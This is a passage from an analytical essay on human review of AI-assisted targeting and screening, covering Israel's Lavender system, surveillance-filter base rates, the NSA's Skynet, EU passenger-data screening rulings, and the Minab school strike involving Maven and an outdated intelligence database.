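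Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the IDF, said in an interview that AI raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day (Ynetnews, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*). Amoroso and colleagues credit this claim to undisclosed sources. Kochavi was describing an 11-day operation in 2021 and a directorate of several hundred people who worked with AI, so the software didn't produce the 100 targets alone. The army attacked about half of them. In 2022, according to JNS, he had claimed only that a year's worth of targets was produced in a month. That is a twelvefold increase, compared with a 730-fold increase from 50 a year to 100 a day. The figures may differ because one describes routine work and the other a war.

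The claim that the army judged staff by their output depends on an unnamed member of the targets division quoted in +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*. This person said, "We work quickly and there is no time to delve deep into the target."

### The army's account

The IDF (2024) describes a more demanding procedure on a web page it last updated in October 2026. An analyst independently examines the evidence and identifies the target, and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. An operational commander who did not identify the target then decides whether to strike. Staff must assess expected civilian harm separately for each strike. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and it does not allow Lavender or the Gospel to be the sole basis for a target.

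In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF went further and denied using any AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In footage that Abraham obtained, the officer describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he says, though he stresses that people make the decisions.

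The army's description of its procedure is easier to believe, because rules can require an independent examination that some units don't carry out. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and raises the question of what analysis and vetting follow the machine's initial analysis.

The rejection rate for Lavender's suggestions would help show how carefully people checked them. If about one in ten suggestions was wrong, analysts who examined each one properly should have rejected roughly that share, while officers who checked only the target's sex would probably have rejected far fewer. The army's account doesn't give a rejection rate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

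Later reporting has revealed more about how much the army uses AI than about how it reviews targets. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that in March 2024 the army was using AI from Microsoft and OpenAI nearly 200 times as much as in the week before the Hamas attack. No outside body appears to have examined the approval records.

### Three minutes to five hours

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. It reported that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets. They conclude that early reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted.

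The Post's investigation only partly supports them. Three minutes is nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds, and five hours is enough for serious analysis. But the Post also reported that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and reduced this to one at the start of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the predictions, and at certain times the only check was that the target was male. One source thought it acceptable in wartime to halve the work, but said "they sometimes cut all the work". Checks as short as B.'s 20 seconds probably happened in some places and periods but were not the general rule.

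Senior commanders could not easily make up for a weak check. Former officials told the Post that the reports commanders received did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. A commander who wanted to be more careful with Lavender's targets would have had trouble identifying them.

Estimates of civilian harm could be crude too. One soldier described a program that his unit had to use for about 50 buildings. It divided the number of people still in a district, estimated from mobile phones, by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the program gave a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. If 1,000 of a district's 4,000 residents remained, a building whose 40 residents had all stayed would still get a green light. The count also left out children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. Human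 Rights Watch (2024) likewise found that four digital tools used by the army in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### Why time was short

Amoroso and colleagues say that time is inherently short in a nuclear alert, whereas superiors induced the shortage in Gaza. B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." Amoroso and colleagues add that people tend to copy those in authority, so a superior's relaxed attitude to the software's advice can spread through a unit.

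Some decisions in Gaza were urgent because a rocket crew could move within minutes, or a man at home could soon leave. But analysts could usually have examined days earlier whether that man belonged to Hamas at all. An alert from "Where's Daddy?" was a reason to confirm quickly that he was at home, but not to rush the earlier decision to put him on the list.

A rough calculation suggests that the pressure to review targets quickly came more from the length of Lavender's list than from the pace of strikes. About 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre early in the war, according to the Post. If half of them vetted targets for eight hours a day, they had 1,200 hours a day for the work. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, so the vetters would have had almost three hours for each, and longer if many of the targets were already in the target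 bank before the war. Reviewing all 37,000 people on Lavender's list would have taken the same staff about five months at five hours each, or a day and a half at three minutes each.

If these assumptions are roughly right, the length of the list was a bigger obstacle to careful review than the number of strikes. Abraham reports that in earlier wars the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a lengthy check of each one. The list was long because, after 7 October, the army decided to make every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, whatever his rank.

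A shortage of time can be justified even when people create it. One of Abraham's sources argued that junior militants weren't worth an intelligence officer's time in a war, even though this meant attacking some people by mistake. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, told the Post that finding and destroying an enemy's capabilities faster shortens a war and reduces casualties. RUSI judged that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Whether or not the pace was justified, the commanders who ordered it are answerable for its effect on the reviews.

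### A failed check or an earlier decision

If the army meant officers to verify each person but the officers had neither the time nor the evidence to do so, the approval step failed. Commanders could have fixed it by shortening the list, requiring officers to confirm who was using the phone, and no longer judging staff by the number of targets.

David Omand, the former GCHQ director, places the human decision earlier, when the rules are set. He told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because machines were malfunctioning. On this view, commanders had control and used it to permit Lavender's errors, since they had tested the system and knew roughly how often it was wrong. Whether they could lawfully do so is a separate question. More conscientious reviewers would have made little difference, because their orders were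 to accept what the software produced.

The two explanations are compatible. According to Abraham, the army dropped the individual checks because a sample had shown 90 percent accuracy, so one decision about the whole list replaced tens of thousands of decisions about particular people. His sources say the army also set a fixed limit on civilian deaths, of up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant, but the IDF insists that it assesses every strike individually.

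B. trusted the statistical approach more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. His view is a serious argument for letting calmer people set a rule in advance, but the rule then has to stay fixed under pressure. According to B., officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough high-scoring targets. Another source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision, and said that such decisions "were not made at high levels".

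If that is accurate, the commanders had accepted a 10 percent error rate for a different list from the one officers were using. To control the system through its threshold, they would have had to approve every change themselves and order a new sample each time.

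## Control over what the filter leaves out

An officer reviewing Lavender's list could remove a name, but he couldn't notice a militant whose score was too low for the list. Anyone who works from a filtered list has this problem, because review can only make the list shorter. Suppose a filter passes on 95 of 100 relevant messages, and the analysts who read them recognise nine out of ten. About 86 of the messages then reach the final assessment. Better analysts could raise that number to at most 95. An agency could have people approve every output and still have no control over the five messages the filter left out.

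### Ten million messages

In another hypothetical case, a filter processes 10 million messages in a day, 100 of which are relevant to an investigation. It flags 95 percent of the relevant messages (its recall) and 0.1 percent of the irrelevant ones (its false-positive rate).

- Of the 100 relevant messages, the filter flags 95 and discards five.
- Of the 9,999,900 irrelevant messages, it flags about 10,000.
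- Analysts receive about 10,095 messages, of which 95, or 0.94 percent, are relevant.

The filter handles 99.9 percent of all messages correctly, yet more than 99 percent of its flags are wrong. Anyone who concludes from the first figure that a flagged message is almost certainly relevant commits the base-rate fallacy, which is to ignore how rare relevant messages are. If 10,000 of the 10 million messages were relevant instead of 100, the same filter's flags would be right almost half the time.

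The five missed messages are among the 9,989,905 that the filter discarded. If analysts checked a random 10,000 of those, they would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding any of the five. For an even chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 1.3 million, which would take one person around six years at 30 seconds per message.

A check that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the filter works. If 10,000 randomly chosen discards contain no relevant message, the agency can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about three in every 10,000 discards are relevant. The filter could still have missed almost 3,000 relevant messages, which would make its recall 3 percent instead of 95. Measuring recall by planting known relevant messages in the stream takes much less work.

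Analysts could instead read the discards that scored just below the threshold to find near misses. But they would still overlook a supplier who calls detonators "spare parts" if the filter scores his messages close to zero. The filter will probably score all his messages that low, so misses tend to come in clusters. If 20 suppliers sent five relevant messages each, a recall of 95 percent could mean that the agency reads most of what each of them wrote, or that it reads everything from 19 suppliers and nothing from the twentieth.

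An agency that later learns the phrase can search for the missing messages only if it has kept what the filter discarded. Keeping the discarded messages for a month would mean storing about 300 million, nearly all from people of no interest to the agency.

### Choosing the threshold

As in the explosives case, a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false positives. The table shows three possible settings for the new filter, assuming that an analyst spends one minute on each flagged message and works eight hours a day.

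| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Messages flagged | Relevant messages discarded | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 1,080 | 20 | 2.3 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 10,095 | 5 | 21 |
| Low | 99% | 1% | 100,098 | 1 | 209 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle means reading 600 more irrelevant messages for each additional relevant one, and lowering it from middle to low means reading 22,500 more for each.

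Whether 22,500 is too many depends on what the extra message might prevent and how much it matters that analysts read strangers' messages. That is a policy decision, so someone accountable for the agency's policy should make it, not the engineers. A minister who orders that the filter miss no more than one relevant message in 100 should know that this requires analysts to open 100,000 messages a day.

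An agency with only 21 analysts gains nothing by choosing the low threshold. If the analysts open flagged messages at random, they will get through a tenth of them and find about ten relevant ones instead of 95. If they start with the highest scores, they will stop roughly at the middle threshold, so the staffing budget in effect sets the threshold.

A better filter makes the choice easier. If new software cut the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent while keeping recall at 95 percent, three analysts could do the work of 21. The agency would then have to decide whether to save the money or lower the threshold to look for the five relevant messages the filter still misses.

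### Skynet

Skynet, an NSA programme that scored Pakistani phone users by how closely they resembled terrorist couriers, is an early example of software with a low error rate being applied to a whole population. Edward Snowden leaked the agency's 2012 slides about it, and The Intercept published them in 2015. The slides gave a false-positive rate of 0.18 percent for one version of the software and 0.008 percent for an improved version. Both figures are for a threshold at which the software missed half the couriers.

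The NSA had records for about 55 million phone users. With a false-positive rate of 0.18 percent, the software would wrongly flag 99,000 of them. The improved version, with a rate of 0.008 percent, would wrongly flag 4,400. If, hypothetically, 100 of the 55 million were couriers, the improved version would find 50 of them, and about 99 percent of its flags would be wrong. The estimate that it missed half was uncertain because the engineers had only seven known couriers to test it on.

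One of the highest scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A journalist who interviews militants may travel and use his phone much as a courier does, so the software could measure his movements correctly and still wrongly flag him as a courier.

The slides describe a way of ranking phone users. They don't show how many of the people Skynet flagged were investigated further, let alone attacked, so they don't establish that it led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people, which some press reports suggested was possible. How much harm the false positives did depends on how analysts used the list, and that remains secret.

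### Screening air passengers in Europe

European governments publish much more about how they screen air passengers. A passenger name record, or PNR, contains booking details such as the route, the luggage and the method of payment. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send these records to a Passenger Information Unit in each country, where software compares them with databases of wanted people and objects. It also checks the records for patterns that police associate with serious crime. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) gives examples such as luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay, or a route that is longer and more expensive than an ordinary traveller would choose.

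The directive requires staff to review every automated match individually by "non-automated means" before the unit passes it on to the police or another authority. The Commission has published the results for the first two years. Germany has published newer figures in government answers to parliamentary questions, including the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

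| | Flagged by software, as a share of passengers | Passed on after review | Share of flags that survived review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 16% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 19% |
| Germany, 2024 | 0.14% (214,240 cases) | 0.06% (89,982) | 42% |
| Germany, 2025 | 0.14% (247,042 cases) | 0.06% (100,406) | 41% |

Germany now combines several matches for the same passenger and flight into one case. For 2022, when it reported individual matches, a Bundestag paper gives 441,608 matches, of which 87,845, or 20 percent, were passed on. At least part of the apparent improvement since then may come from the change in counting, so the table doesn't show that German screening is more than twice as accurate as the EU average was.

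Even so, these reviewers clearly do more than approve what the software produces. In 2025 they rejected 59 percent of the German cases.

The reviewers also seem to have enough time for each case. The German unit has 100 staff. If half of them review cases for 220 days a year, each reviewer handles about 22 cases a day and can spend about 21 minutes on a case. If the software flagged 0.59 percent of passengers, as in the EU in 2019, the same staff would have five minutes per case.

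A flag that survives review may not be useful. About 76,000 of the cases that Germany passed on in 2025 concerned wanted objects, and the government has no figures on what came of them. In 12,819 of the other 24,000 or so, officers found the passenger and confirmed that he or she was the person sought. Of those, 1,556 involved people wanted for arrest. In Belgium, the unit sent 4,087 alerts to the authorities in 2025, and 313 of them led to arrests or other action, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium made 80 arrests last year by analysing passenger data* (2026). Some of the other alerts may have been correct, since police sometimes only want to know that a suspect has travelled.

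### Names and patterns

About 98 percent of the German cases in 2025 came from database comparisons, which are relatively easy to review. For example, if a passenger has the same name as a wanted man, an officer can compare their dates of birth.

Only 4,615 cases came from patterns, although Germany had 83 patterns in use in October 2025. An officer reviewing one of these cases can confirm that the passenger paid in cash and took a strange route, but this shows only that the software read the booking correctly. The officer needs other evidence to find out whether the passenger is a smuggler. The German answers don't include the number of pattern cases that remained after review, so the overall rate of 41 percent is very weak evidence of how well the patterns work.

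Critics of the system have focused on its false positives. Korff (2024), in *Did the PNR judgment address the core issues raised by mass surveillance?*, argues that the EU's highest court didn't address the base-rate fallacy when it ruled on the directive, and calls this a lethal defect. An article on Verfassungsblog (2023) adds that the court didn't say how many false positives would make such a system disproportionate. The criticism is strongest for matches to patterns, because terrorists are extremely rare among passengers and many innocent people book unusual trips. It is weaker for database matches, where a reviewer can often tell within minutes whether the match is correct.

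### Passengers whom the software never flags

None of these figures gives the system's recall. A government could measure part of it for database matches by counting the wanted people whom officers caught at passport control after the software had failed to flag them. For patterns, it would need to know how many smugglers and terrorists got through unnoticed.

Some gaps result from deliberate choices. The airlines connected to the German system carried about 91 percent of passengers in 2026, and the law doesn't cover private flights. When members of parliament asked what the government knew about the use of private aircraft for money laundering and for smuggling people, drugs or weapons, it replied that it had no findings. The system doesn't collect the data that might reveal smuggling on private planes, so the lack of findings isn't evidence that smugglers avoid them. Even a careful reviewer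 couldn't correct this omission, but parliament could do so by changing the law.

### What the Court of Justice requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive in June 2022, in case C-817/19, but interpreted it narrowly. It described the number of false positives as "fairly substantial", with at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 wrongly matched. (The Commission's percentages put the 2019 figure slightly lower, at about 81 percent.) The Court held that, because of these errors, the system's suitability essentially depends on the human review working properly.

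It therefore set requirements for the review. Each unit must give its reviewers clear and objective criteria and keep records of their work. A unit may pass on a match only if the review produces something capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's result. Staff must update the patterns regularly to reduce false positives, and the patterns must take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt.

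The Court also held that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that if nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, a reviewer cannot check the result and the passenger cannot challenge it.

Lawyers disagree about how far this goes. According to another article on Verfassungsblog, the passage is ambiguous and may allow machine learning under very strict conditions. On a literal reading, an agency could train a model on past cases, fix its weights, and have people approve it before use. But the Court's concern about opacity would apply to that model too, unless it could give reasons a reviewer could check. The literal reading protects people's control over the filter, while the concern about opacity protects their ability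 to question a particular flag, and a system could provide one without the other.

People also have to justify which flights they screen. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) recommends that governments reassess their selection of flights within the EU at least every six months. The selection must be based on facts and evidence; a police officer's hunch isn't enough. By the end of 2025, Germany was screening every route into the country from elsewhere in the EU. The Board would accept such broad coverage if the government had assessed the flights individually.

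The Court said much less about false negatives. It acknowledged that they could make the system less suitable for its purpose, but held that they didn't make it unsuitable. Courts may concentrate on false positives partly because a passenger whom police wrongly stop knows about it and can sue. The victim of a trafficker whom the software overlooked will probably never find out that there was a record it could have flagged.

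### Approving the search terms

The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that hears cases against 46 states, dealt more directly with the filter in its 2021 Big Brother Watch judgment. It accepted that bulk interception, in which an agency collects large quantities of communications and searches them afterwards, can be lawful in principle. Milford (2021), a British barrister, explains that governments have wide discretion to choose such a system but less over its safeguards, which the court assesses against eight criteria.

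The court required "end-to-end safeguards" because the intrusion grows with each stage of the process. According to the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021), the court's stages run from the initial retention of communications to what happens to the material after analysts have examined it. A safeguard at one stage can't replace the others, so even perfect discretion by the analyst who handles a message doesn't justify the search term that selected it.

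In *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the court announced its judges' unanimous finding that the British system violated the right to privacy. Nobody independent of the government had authorised the interception. Warrant applications hadn't specified the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms linked to a particular person, such as an email address, without prior internal approval. Britain had replaced the relevant law before the judgment.

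The court wanted whoever authorises the interception to know at least the categories of search terms. This gives an outsider some control over the filter before it discards anything. The court didn't ask for an outside body to approve every term in advance, which would be impractical for an agency that uses thousands and changes them often.

These safeguards are meant to protect privacy, but they may increase the number of misses, because an agency that must justify its search terms has a reason to use fewer. But an independent reviewer could also ask what the terms leave out. In the explosives case from the first section, the filter looks for words for explosives in three languages. A judge who saw that category on a warrant application might ask which languages people speak across the border and learn that the filter omits a fourth.

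## Control over the data beneath a recommendation, and the Minab school strike

A judge who asks about a filter's search terms may learn that the filter omits a language, but won't find out that the records it searches are out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. People familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry say that an American intelligence database still listed the building as part of a naval facility. Several people had reviewed the target before the strike, and the wrong entry misled them too.

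### What the Maven Smart System does

American planners prepared the opening attack with the Maven Smart System, which Palantir sells to the Pentagon. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the system combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data in a single program. Maven uses a language model to scan and summarise documents. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and work out which munitions and how much fuel an attack would need. According to Albergotti, this reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

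Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior American officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Air Force Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These are the accuracy figures most often quoted for Maven, but they come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and image recognition has improved a great deal since then. Even current figures would not explain much of what went wrong in Minab. Software can recognise a building correctly in every photograph and still display the wrong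 owner if it takes the owner's name from a database that nobody has corrected.

### How the school stayed on a target list

The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, so most of what follows depends on unnamed people who described the findings to journalists. The satellite images are better evidence because outsiders have examined them too.

The school building once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite branch of Iran's military. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school was still less than 100 yards from a naval installation. But it had its own entrances, a playground and sports markings, all visible from above years before the attack, according to The New Indian Express's summary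 of Bloomberg's account of the inquiry.

In 2019 an American analyst studying possible future targets noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Other people reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

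The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff often have to enter changes by hand. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, judged it "unable to meet current needs". Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years late. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source, according to the Los Angeles Times. MIDB also holds the no-strike lists of places that American forces must not attack. A planner who checked whether the school was on a no-strike list would therefore have been consulting the same database that contained the mistake.

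After negotiations with Iran collapsed, planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. Three people told CNN that officials had received repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that senior officers ignored these warnings. The New York Times found that targeting staff were using seven-year-old images.

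The proposed target went through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting specialists, lawyers and commanders. Investigators reportedly found that confidence in the building's military classification stayed high at every stage. The attack began at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Officials cited in the Hindustan Times said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

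### The checks that might have caught it

Target vetting would have been the obvious stage at which to find the mistake, but American doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for attacks planned for the first day of a war. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, did vet targets before the campaign. The Decoder adds that it is unclear whether anyone started the optional procedure. That procedure would have involved reviewing new images and any disagreement about what the site was, which might have brought the 2019 remark to light.

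The Pentagon also had specialists in preventing civilian harm. According to Michigan Public (2026), they worked with commanders to make sure that targets were military and helped draw up no-strike lists that included schools. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, cut these teams by about 90 percent. The New Indian Express reports that Centcom's team went from ten people to one, and that no one on it reviewed the Minab site.

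Other reports describe a larger team. Talking Points Memo, reprinting a ProPublica investigation, reports that Centcom refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign, and Hvylya, citing The Economist, puts the team at a third of its former size. The figures are compatible if Centcom cut the team to one person and then rebuilt it to three or four.

The original ten would not necessarily have saved the school. If they had divided 1,000 targets among themselves and worked twelve hours a day for three days, they could have spent about 22 minutes on each. A team of three would have had six and a half minutes, and one person about two. Twenty-two minutes is enough to compare an old satellite photograph with a recent one or to search the internet for a school at that address. But a specialist who spent the time reading only the MIDB entry would have seen the building listed as a naval facility.

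### How many people died

Published death tolls range from about 150 to almost 200. The higher ones mostly date from the first weeks, when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175 dead and Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* gave the Iranian government's figures as 168 to 180. In early April, the prosecutor in Minab announced a final count of 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists the 156 as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. The dead pupils included 73 boys, although early reports described a girls' school.

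A UN mission that investigated the attack arrived at a similar number. It attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day, 22 of them in the city of Lamerd, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That leaves 156 for Minab, so the Los Angeles Times' total of "nearly 200" is probably too high. Bloomberg counts 123 dead children instead of 120, perhaps because some of the children weren't pupils.

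The mission's figure may not confirm the prosecutor's, since both seem to come from Iranian officials. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, provides a better check. It spent months compiling the names and ages of the dead from public sources. Its article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* recounts how the Associated Press drew on that work for its own reconstruction, which found that the strike killed more than 100 children. The best available estimate is about 156 deaths, including some 120 children.

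### What the official inquiries have found

Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, ordered the American inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted the results in April, according to the Los Angeles Times. Bloomberg later reported that investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. The US government hasn't publicly accepted responsibility, and in June President Trump said he doubted that anyone could ever determine fault.

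In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials told reporters that the inquiry had been almost finished for months, but the Pentagon maintained that it was still going on. If the bill became law in that form, the Pentagon could postpone the deadline by not declaring the report complete.

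In findings published in September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the compound next door. The mission regarded the school as clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission also found that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly. It therefore saw "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and the findings aren't binding. The White House and the State Department rejected them.

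Cooper, however, testified to Congress that the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. If the mission is right that American forces aimed at the school building, missiles elsewhere on the same land wouldn't explain why.

The mission also found that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. The leaked accounts of the American inquiry don't emphasise this. The finding may be compatible with the story of the outdated database. An officer who believes that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard will find it plausible that one of the Guard's commanders is inside. The same report about a primary school would seem odd and might lead the officer to ask for more evidence. If that is what happened, the wrong entry also made doubtful intelligence easier to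 believe.

### People or software

Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti in March that people, not AI, were to blame. The compound was a fixed site that had probably been on Centcom's target list for years, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images or had failed to put what they knew into the database. They had also overlooked public information, including Iranian business listings in which Reuters found the school.

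This is a convincing account of where the mistake began, since the entry was wrong long before planners used Maven in Iran. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. That depends on what information it receives. Software that compared current images with old ones might well have detected the new wall, but software that relied on MIDB would have repeated the error.

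The military had software for comparing satellite images in fine detail, which could have revealed the change. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers would normally have requested such a comparison if they had noticed an anomaly. But a reviewer who had only old images and a database entry that showed no uncertainty would not have seen one, and so would have had no reason to request the comparison.

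The American investigators reportedly attributed a larger role to AI than Albergotti's sources did. According to the Hindustan Times, officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was the cause.

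Both claims may be true. If so, staff believed that Maven was checking the age of the intelligence, while its supplier thought this was someone else's job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described a similar failure of tracing, in which programmers rely on commanders to use a machine properly, but the commanders overestimate what it can do. In Minab, their tracing condition would have required at least one person to know that Maven didn't check for outdated entries and to accept responsibility for making sure that somebody did.

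The public evidence doesn't show that Maven proposed the school as a target. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes, citing The New York Times, that the attack did not necessarily involve the version of Maven that contains a language model. AI probably contributed less directly, by letting planners prepare more than 1,000 targets in a few days and by giving some staff the impression that a check had taken place. Without Maven, planners might have had to leave the school off the first day's list because they couldn't process so many targets, but the database would still have been wrong on the second day.

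A commander can be responsible for verifying intelligence but lack the staff to do it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first led the project that became Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But according to The Decoder, he also described targeting as a neglected profession that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

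### When reviewers and software share a source

In Gaza, the officer called B. said he checked only whether a target was a man. The reviewers of the Minab target may have been much more conscientious. But a lawyer asked whether American forces may attack an enemy naval facility will correctly answer yes, and an officer may choose a suitable weapon for it, without either of them checking that the target is a naval facility. The reviewers worked from the same premise as the software, so their approval provided no independent evidence that the site was a naval facility.

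Reviewers usually catch more mistakes when they have more time. But they will almost never catch a mistake in a record that they have no other way to check, however much time they have.

Suppose planners propose 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong. In eight cases, a careful reader can find the mistake in the file, perhaps because the coordinates don't match the description. In the other twelve, the file is consistent but out of date. Each reviewer independently catches 70 percent of the mistakes visible in the file and none of the others. Someone who compares the file with a recent photograph of the site catches 70 percent of the outdated files.

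| Who checks the 1,000 targets | Visible mistakes left | Outdated entries left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reading the file | 2.4 | 12 | 14.4 |
| Five reviewers reading the same file | 0.02 | 12 | 12 |
| One reviewer, plus one person with recent photographs | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6 |

Four extra reviewers together remove only two or three mistakes, while one person with different evidence removes more than eight. The five approvals may also mislead a commander into seeing five separate confirmations when, for an outdated entry, five people have read the same old observation.

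Much the same applies when the second reader is a machine. The Hindustan Times reports that after the strike became public, Palantir built tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. If these tools check only what is in MIDB, they will add very little. Such tools could have helped in Minab if they had also searched the tool that contained the analyst's remark. The Los Angeles Times reports that some targeting experts want automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps. These would help mainly because the people who update public maps don't work from American intelligence files.

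Public sources can be wrong too, and an enemy who knew about the check could register a missile depot as a school. So a mismatch should lead a person to investigate before anyone attacks, but it should not automatically protect the site.

Gathering fresh evidence can take a long time. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, American intelligence staff needed more than a year to update several thousand old targets with new satellite images and other information. Planners with a few days couldn't have done that for Iran. But looking for signs of civilian use is a much smaller job than updating everything known about a site. If each check took 30 minutes, 21 analysts could check 1,000 targets in three eight-hour days.

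The database entry could also have been corrected before the war. The school had been walled off for about a decade, and an analyst had noticed the changes seven years before the attack. That analyst had better information than the commanders, but the remark had no effect on the entry. An agency could give such remarks more power by suspending a target whenever any analyst records a doubt about what it is, and keeping it suspended until somebody resolves the doubt with new evidence. Under this rule, a mistaken analyst could take a real naval base off the list for several months. In 2019, when the United States was not at war with Iran, that would have done very little harm.

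## Control when a language model writes the analysis

The 2019 remark about the school in Minab could have reached a commander only if whoever wrote the commander's briefing had found it and thought it worth including. Language models now do some of that writing, so they partly determine which remarks a commander sees.

An analyst has more to do when a model gives her a score than when it writes the analysis. Suppose a ranking model gives the freight broker 91 out of 100. The analyst has to work out why he scored so highly, and if she can't find a good reason, she may suspect that there isn't one. A language model gives her a finished page with the reasons, the supporting messages and an estimate of how likely the conclusion is. If the page is right, this saves her a great deal of work. But the model has also selected a few messages out of hundreds, written "very likely" instead of "likely",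 and left out some doubts. The analyst is supposed to test the model's argument, but she has no other argument to compare it with.

A language model is also harder to adjust. A team leader can lower a threshold from 80 to 60 and count the extra names, but no comparable setting controls how readily a model treats a coincidence as a pattern.

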